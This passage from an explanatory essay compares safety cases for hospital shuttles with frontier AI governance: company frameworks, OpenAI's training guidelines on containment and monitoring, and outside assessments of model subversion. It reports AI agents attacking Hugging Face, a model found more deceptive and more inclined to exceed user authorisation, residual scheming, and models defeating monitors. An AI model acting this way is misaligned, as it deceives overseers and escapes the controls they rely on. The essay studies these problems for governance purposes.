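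A careful driver is also a harder standard to meet than average traffic. If reckless drivers caused 40 percent of casualties while driving only a small share of the distance, the shuttles would have to drive about 12 million km without an injury, instead of 7 million, to show that they meet the standard.

The assessor also has to know whose risk counts. Sentient Futures, an advocacy group, proposed including animals in the definition of "other road users". The experts replied that the draft already listed animal behaviours alongside those of pedestrians and cyclists, and some asked whether vehicles would have to respond to insects. They agreed to discuss the proposal further.

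A manufacturer may pass its SMS audit but submit a weak case. The instruments require both the audit and the case, so an assessor should not use the audit to fill a gap in the argument. Assessors will be tempted to do so, because a certificate is more definite than a judgement about reasonable risk. If the shuttles' developer has no wheelchair trials, the assessor should ask for them before approval and not accept a promise to monitor wheelchair users in service instead. The assessor should also revisit the audit, because a company whose own reviewers passed a hospital shuttle without asking about wheelchairs may have an SMS that works less well than its certificate suggests.

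It is harder to decide how a weak case should affect the certificate, especially if another authority issued it. One proposal would require a single authority to issue the certificates for a manufacturer's management systems and approve the vehicle. Industry associations objected in September 2026 that manufacturers would need the same systems approved two or three times. They also pointed out that nobody had settled what happens to a management system's other certificates when an authority challenges one of them. A single authority would at least see the weak case and the audit together. If separate authorities handle them, the one that reads the case needs a way to tell the other what it found.

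## Frontier AI: safety cases, risk reports and company frameworks

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, also write some documents about the company and others about a single system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a *safety framework*, a company-wide policy for managing severe risks from all of a developer's models, from a safety case, which covers only one system. A safety framework usually lists dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, sets a threshold for each, and states what precautions the developer will take when a model crosses it.

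Even an excellent framework may provide no evidence about the next model. Buhl and colleagues also insist that a safety case must show that the system is safe. Using the best available tests or following a respected standard isn't enough. They say readers should presume the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise.

### What developers now write

If a developer of the most capable models signs the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, it has to write both a framework for the company and, before putting a model on the market, a report on that model. The report has to explain why the model's risks are acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions in which that justification would no longer hold.

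OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* with this code in mind in May 2026. According to OpenAI (2026), the framework explains how the company's practices fit the code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, while the older Preparedness Framework remains the basis for managing the most serious risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers released models and, for some risks, models OpenAI uses only internally. It draws on ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation.

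Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rewrote its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. The new version relies on Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the risks from its models, and on roadmaps for improving safety.

| Document | What it mainly establishes | Form it is closest to |
|---|---|---|
| Framework under the EU code | How the developer will find, judge and reduce severe risks | Management system |
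| Model report under the EU code | Why the risks of this model are acceptable | Argument, based on a risk assessment |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | How the company's practices fit the EU code and Californian law | Management system |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | How much risk the company thinks its models pose | Risk management |

Developers differ in how far their model reports present an argument. A developer that lists test scores and then declares the risk acceptable has described its evidence but left out the warrant, the reasoning that connects the evidence to the conclusion. Many British safety cases left it out too.

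### OpenAI's guidelines, part by part

On 28 September 2026, two months after discovering that its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI published guidelines titled *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. They concern *reinforcement learning*, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. The guidelines recommend that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run of a frontier model. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star" because it doubts that cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

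The table combines details from The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* with the headings that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz picked out in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. A model is *aligned* if it reliably acts as its developers intend.

| Part of the guidelines | What a developer would do | What this supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and grading | Review the tasks, and penalise models that cheat on them | Control of a hazard |
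| Measuring alignment | Test the model, track whether it recognises tests, and set results that block progress | Evidence, and a criterion fixed in advance |
| Containment | Isolate models during training, and have testers attack the barriers | Control of a hazard, with evidence that it works |
| Monitoring | Watch what the model does, alert somebody on call, and pause the run automatically | Control of a hazard |
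| Dissents | Ask people beforehand how the run could go wrong | A search for defeaters |
| Approvals | Get agreement from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist | Named people who accept the risk |
| Residual risk | Account for the risks that remain | Risk assessment |
| Escalation and investigation | Respond more strongly to worse incidents, find root causes, and publish the findings | Operating practices of an SMS |

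Most rows are controls or operating practices, and the residual-risk row is risk assessment. The search for dissent comes closest to the argument form, because it gives people who doubt the run a recognised way to say why. But none of the rows is a top claim. A developer could do everything in the table and still have to explain why the controls together make the run safe enough.

That explanation would be hard to write. Suppose training produces a badly behaved model once in 100 runs, the containment fails once in 100 attempts, and the monitoring misses one escape in 100. If the three failures are independent, all of them happen together once in a million. But a model capable enough to defeat one safeguard may be better than average at defeating the next. If the monitoring misses half of the escapes that such a model makes, the figure rises to

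$0.01 \times 0.01 \times 0.5 = 1 \text{ in } 20{,}000$

which is fifty times higher. The guidelines' controls could be identical in both cases, so the argument needs evidence about how they fail together.

Mowshowitz thinks the full list would greatly improve on current practice, but he doubts that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and he worries about relying on a list of risks. He would also count it as an incident whenever a model intends or attempts something harmful, even if a safeguard stops it. This is like recording near misses in the pool's incident book, and it seems right for the same reason, since a developer that records only successful escapes will miss the chance to learn from attempts that did little or no harm.

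The September guidelines don't cover deployment. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a broader system in which a model needs one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before its public release. OpenAI lists safety cases among its "new processes". This resembles the Ministry of Defence's SMP12, where a team produces a report at each decision point. During training, OpenAI relies more on containment and monitoring because it is less certain of the model's alignment. A safety case for training can't be reused unchanged for release, because the safeguards that support its claim will have changed.

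### Does a safety case replace a risk model?

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, fear that developers will write safety cases without first modelling the risk. By risk modelling they mean two connected tasks: building scenarios that trace the steps from a source of danger to a harm, and estimating how likely each scenario is and how severe the harm would be. A manager needs the estimates to decide which scenarios to deal with first, and needs the scenarios because an estimate made without one may leave out the step that matters most.

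Developers mostly publish measurements of what their models can do. Touzet and colleagues point out that such a score is an input to a risk model and gives little information about who might misuse the AI model, against whom, or with what result. Similarly, the hospital needed more than the shuttles' stopping distance to estimate how many people they would hit. It also had to know how often people walk out from behind ambulances.

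They say safety cases can't fill this gap, because a case does not aim to cover every scenario or to estimate likelihood and severity. They want safety cases to draw on risk models. In one arrangement they describe, regulators require developers to model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits society has set in advance.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, reply in effect that a proper safety case has never been separate from risk management. In established industries, engineers manage the risks first, then explain and justify the result with an argument. Feakins and colleagues think that much of the recent work on frontier AI uses the term "safety case" but leaves out this foundation. For example, one published case claimed that an AI system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack and attached evidence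 directly to the claim, with no argument connecting the two.

They also object to cases that consider a system only when it is ready for release. In their comparison, an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and a test flight without a crash is one small part of the evidence. A case for an AI model should likewise cover the choice of training data, training methods and monitoring after release.

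Both papers call for the argument to rest on a risk assessment, so they disagree less than their statements about safety cases suggest. Touzet and colleagues describe what AI developers have tended to write, while Feakins and colleagues describe what engineers in other fields should write. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) supports their shared complaint. It finds that new safety practices for frontier AI are often inconsistent with established risk management and may even undermine it.

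The two approaches still differ in who decides what is acceptable. Touzet and colleagues describe an arrangement in which a regulator compares a result with a limit fixed beforehand. A developer writing a safety case may instead choose its own limit and argue that it has been met. The approaches can be combined if the regulator sets the limit and the developer argues that its estimate is sound. Similarly, a patients' group might insist on a stricter standard for the hospital's shuttles and leave the engineers to show that the shuttles meet it.

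The comparison with aircraft is also weak. An engineer who thickens a turbine blade can calculate much of the effect. Touzet and colleagues stress that AI developers have no blueprint for their models, because training adjusts billions of numbers that nobody chose individually. Careful decisions about training data are still evidence, but developers often have to test the finished model to find out what effect those decisions had.

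### When the harm could be unlimited

Feakins and colleagues point out a problem with the usual way of calculating risk, which is to multiply likelihood by severity. If human extinction is infinitely bad, then a model with even a negligible chance of causing it poses an infinite risk. They suggest that the ALARP test eases this problem.

The test doesn't help by itself, because a duty holder may refuse a precaution only if $C > D \times B$, and no cost is high enough when the benefit $B$ is infinite. The developer would have to adopt every precaution that lowered the chance at all, including never training the model.

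The test works again if people agree on a finite value. At £2 million for each death averted, the lives of 8 billion people come to £16,000 trillion. Removing a chance of extinction of 1 in 10 million a year would then be worth

$10^{-7} \times £1.6 \times 10^{16} = £1.6\text{ billion a year}$

before anyone applies a disproportion factor. (This counts only people alive today.) With a chance of 1 in 10 billion the same precaution would be worth £1.6 million. Since nobody has good grounds for choosing between those probabilities, ALARP gives the developer a procedure to follow but no dependable answer.

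Their smaller examples are easier to use. Feakins and colleagues cite research in which OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research reduced the rate of scheming, where a model secretly pursues aims its developers don't share, from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. They treat the remaining scheming as a possible residual risk for somebody to accept. Just under 1 percent of a million similar tasks is almost 10,000 cases, so before accepting the risk, that person would want to know how closely the tests resembled real use and what a model could do in the worst of those cases.

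### Greenblatt's objection

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects to safety cases for frontier AI because of their "epistemic effects", meaning their effects on what people come to believe. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks developers should put their effort into collecting evidence. Writing a case could do harm if a release date depends on finishing it. The team would have to write an explanation for each worrying test result, and after writing enough of these explanations, they may find them convincing.

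Feakins and colleagues answer that he has described a badly made safety case. Engineers call the result "paper safety". A case based on risk management would have collected evidence about dangers from the start of development. Buhl and colleagues add that an explicit argument helps the developer and outsiders find weak points in a risk assessment, though they acknowledge little empirical evidence that safety cases work.

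The first answer is a better defence of the method than of the companies using it, because a developer can say that its case began with the hazards and still choose hazards it already knows how to control. Greenblatt's alternative has the same problem, since somebody has to decide which evidence to collect under the same deadline.

A risk report has the advantage that it can be a good report even if it concludes that the risk is high, whereas a safety case that concludes the system is unsafe has failed at its purpose. People who want an honest estimate may therefore do better to ask for one directly and make a separate group responsible for arguing that the model should be released. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* reports that experts disagree about how much effort AI governance should devote to safety cases, and that some would put transparency first. The experts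 also thought that comprehensive safety cases for catastrophic risks were unlikely for at least four years.

### "The risk is below the threshold"

The risk-management form can appear inside an argument, when a developer claims that the risk is below some threshold and offers the risk assessment as its reason. Buhl and colleagues sketch such a case for an invented model that anyone with a free account could use. They define an unacceptable risk as a yearly chance of at least 1 in 10 million of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The case argues that the model can't cause such an event even if it tries. The evidence includes capability tests, attempts by outsiders to draw dangerous behaviour out of the model, and a forecast of how much people could improve it after release.

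They present the sketch only as an illustration and don't claim that it would be good enough. Its limit is stricter than the HSE's limit for a single accident with 50 or more deaths, which is 1 in 5,000 a year. For accidents that kill 50 people, the HSE's limit works out to an average of at most 0.01 deaths a year. For accidents that kill 1,000, the sketch's limit works out to 0.0001, a hundred times less.

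Experience could never confirm it, because by the rule of three the developer would need 30 million years of use without a disaster. The case has to rely on the tests. Suppose that a model which passes them all still has a 1 percent chance of being dangerously capable, and that such a model would have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing the event. The total risk is then

$0.01 \times 0.001 = 1 \text{ in } 100{,}000 \text{ a year}$

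which is a hundred times too high. To meet the limit, the developer would have to be 99.99 percent sure that its tests had not missed anything. Researchers who build quantified models of AI misuse face a similar difficulty in getting from a test score to real harm. For now, a developer could defend a threshold for capabilities, such as a score on a named test, much more easily than a threshold for deaths. But then it has to explain why the capability threshold is in the right place.

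### "We followed our framework"

A developer can also base a safety argument on its safety management system. It states that it has a framework for severe risks, shows that it followed the framework for a given model, and concludes that the model is safe enough. Buhl and colleagues accept the first two statements as a useful part of a safety case but say the developer must also explain why following the framework avoids unacceptable risk.

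The short version of the argument omits at least four premises. The framework must list the dangers that matter and set low enough thresholds for them. Tests must reveal when a model crosses a threshold, and the safeguards must be strong enough for a model that does. Compliance records can be perfect even if any of these premises is false. If an assessor is 90 percent confident of each premise, and the premises are independent, they should be about 66 percent confident that all four are true.

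Civil aviation relies on a similar inference, since developers of airliner software meet the objectives in DO-178C without an explicit argument that those objectives are sufficient. But over decades of flights, investigators have traced very few serious incidents to software. Frontier models have no comparable record, and each new model may be able to do things that the people who wrote the framework never considered.

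The developer also writes the framework and can change it. Semafor reported that Anthropic's February 2026 policy dropped the company's earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A company may have good reasons for such a change, such as expecting less careful competitors to continue anyway. But it could then comply with its framework while continuing development that the earlier version would have required it to pause, even though the model's risks had not changed.

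David Robinson helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches before he resigned. According to CNA's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*, he wrote in October 2026 that the company was not taking as much care as he thought necessary. He objected to its practice of releasing systems and then strengthening the safeguards when problems emerged, and wanted precautions more like those in nuclear power and aviation. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

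In CNA's summary, Robinson did not accuse OpenAI of breaking its rules. This makes his criticism more relevant to the inference, because a company could comply with its framework on all 12 launches and still have a culture that a drafter of the framework considered unsafe. But his is only one account, and his former colleagues may judge the same launches differently. OpenAI did hold back GPT-6.1 Astra in September after internal tests found it more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to exceed what a user had authorised, which is some evidence that its process can stop a release.

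An assessor can learn more from a developer's breach of its own framework than from its compliance. If the developer skipped a test that the framework requires, the assessor has good reason to doubt the rest of its case, whereas running every test shows only that the developer did what it planned. Compliance would be much stronger evidence if outsiders had examined the framework's reasoning once, in detail. Developers could then rely on that work in each later safety case and concentrate on whether the new model still fits the assumptions.

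### Where does the system end?

The claim about the hospital's shuttles specified a software version, a road and a speed limit. Anyone writing a case for a general-purpose model has to decide what to specify instead. A nurse may use the model to summarise notes while a programmer lets it run commands on a company's servers, and the developer may not have anticipated either use. York's BIG template has a module for such models, but research on how to write the argument is at an early stage.

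Buhl and colleagues use "operational context" broadly. In their sketch, it mostly covers who can access the model and how. Anyone with a free account can use the model through the developer's own service, where an AI assistant monitors for suspected misuse and refers it to staff. This defines the context by things the developer controls rather than by a list of uses, which nobody could complete. If the developer instead let people download the model and run it on their own computers, the same safety case would no longer apply, because the assistant would not be monitoring that use.

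People can also make a model more capable after release by giving it better instructions or connecting it to other software. The sketch allows for one year of expected improvement of this kind, and for extra training that uses up to a tenth of the original computing power. Once either allowance runs out, the developer must prepare a new case. This rule is sensible, but the one-year allowance depends on a forecast. If improvement is twice as fast as expected, the allowance lasts six months, and the developer will notice only if it keeps measuring what people can do with the model. A dynamic safety case could attach that measurement to the claim.

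A claim that is true of one agent may also be false of a thousand copies that can work together. OpenAI now tests whether its models can communicate with agents they are supposed to be isolated from, so it evidently treats the group as part of what it has to make safe.

Training is an easier setting in one respect. OpenAI thinks developers should train frontier models with no live internet access, which gives the operating context a physical boundary that a public service lacks. However, the model changes during the run and may gain abilities that the model described in the safety case did not have. This is a good reason to require documentation before a developer continues a run as well as before it starts one. A case for an earlier model also can't simply carry over to a newer version, which may behave worse. GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, did worse on alignment than GPT-6 Astra.

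### Outside assessors and the White House accord

On 29 September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, and it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The commitments are mostly about how the companies run themselves, so an auditor could confirm that a company had kept them all without deciding whether any of its models was safe enough.

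On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It presents the agreements as part of meeting the accord and says the first assessments will complement its safety cases. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the assessors will get some of the internal resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including unfinished models, training data and monitoring systems. He welcomes the choice of assessors but says the access falls short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, offered in September, when he promised to match Anthropic's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

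Apollo's assignment goes further into the argument form than an audit of internal controls would. A team of six will spend four months examining four claims about subversion, which here means a model covertly working against its developers' intentions:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
- Strong tests and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's employees were using them.
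- Anyone monitoring the models could detect the reasoning behind it.

The last claim supports the two before it. If the assessors can't detect the reasoning behind subversion, a clean result from the tests or internal use is much weaker evidence, just as the shuttle's own log could not show a pedestrian its software had failed to detect. Apollo should report on the last claim first, or at least say how much the others depend on it.

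Apollo will publish two reports, including any questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, even the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It may publish what it learned from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Readers outside the company may thus learn what the assessors concluded without being able to check the reasoning. That is better than having only the developer's word, but they will have to trust Apollo's judgement, much as a French regulator may have to trust a Japanese one about a car.

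### Showing that safeguards are sufficient

In late 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that every developer should have to show that its safeguards are sufficient whenever its models are about to cross a set capability threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the thresholds would be part of common standards, so that a company that took more precautions would not fall behind its competitors. The first threshold would focus on whether people can monitor what the models do. OpenAI did not specify who would enforce the thresholds or what role governments would play.

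To measure capability, OpenAI favours *perplexity* in combination with other tests. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text:

$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next, and $N$ is the number of pieces. A model that always gives the right continuation a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better predictor has a lower perplexity.

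The measure is precise, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that it is hard to compare between laboratories. It also misses improvements from letting a model reason step by step. A developer could therefore make its system much more capable without getting closer to the threshold that would require it to show anything. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from the company's internal code.

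Even with a better measure, someone would have to decide what counts as showing that the safeguards are sufficient. Chemical companies and their inspectors argued for years over the word "demonstrate", even though the plants were familiar and the pressure vessels had design standards. A regulator of frontier AI could avoid some of these arguments by stating in advance how much risk is acceptable, how certain it needs to be, and which evidence it expects to check itself.
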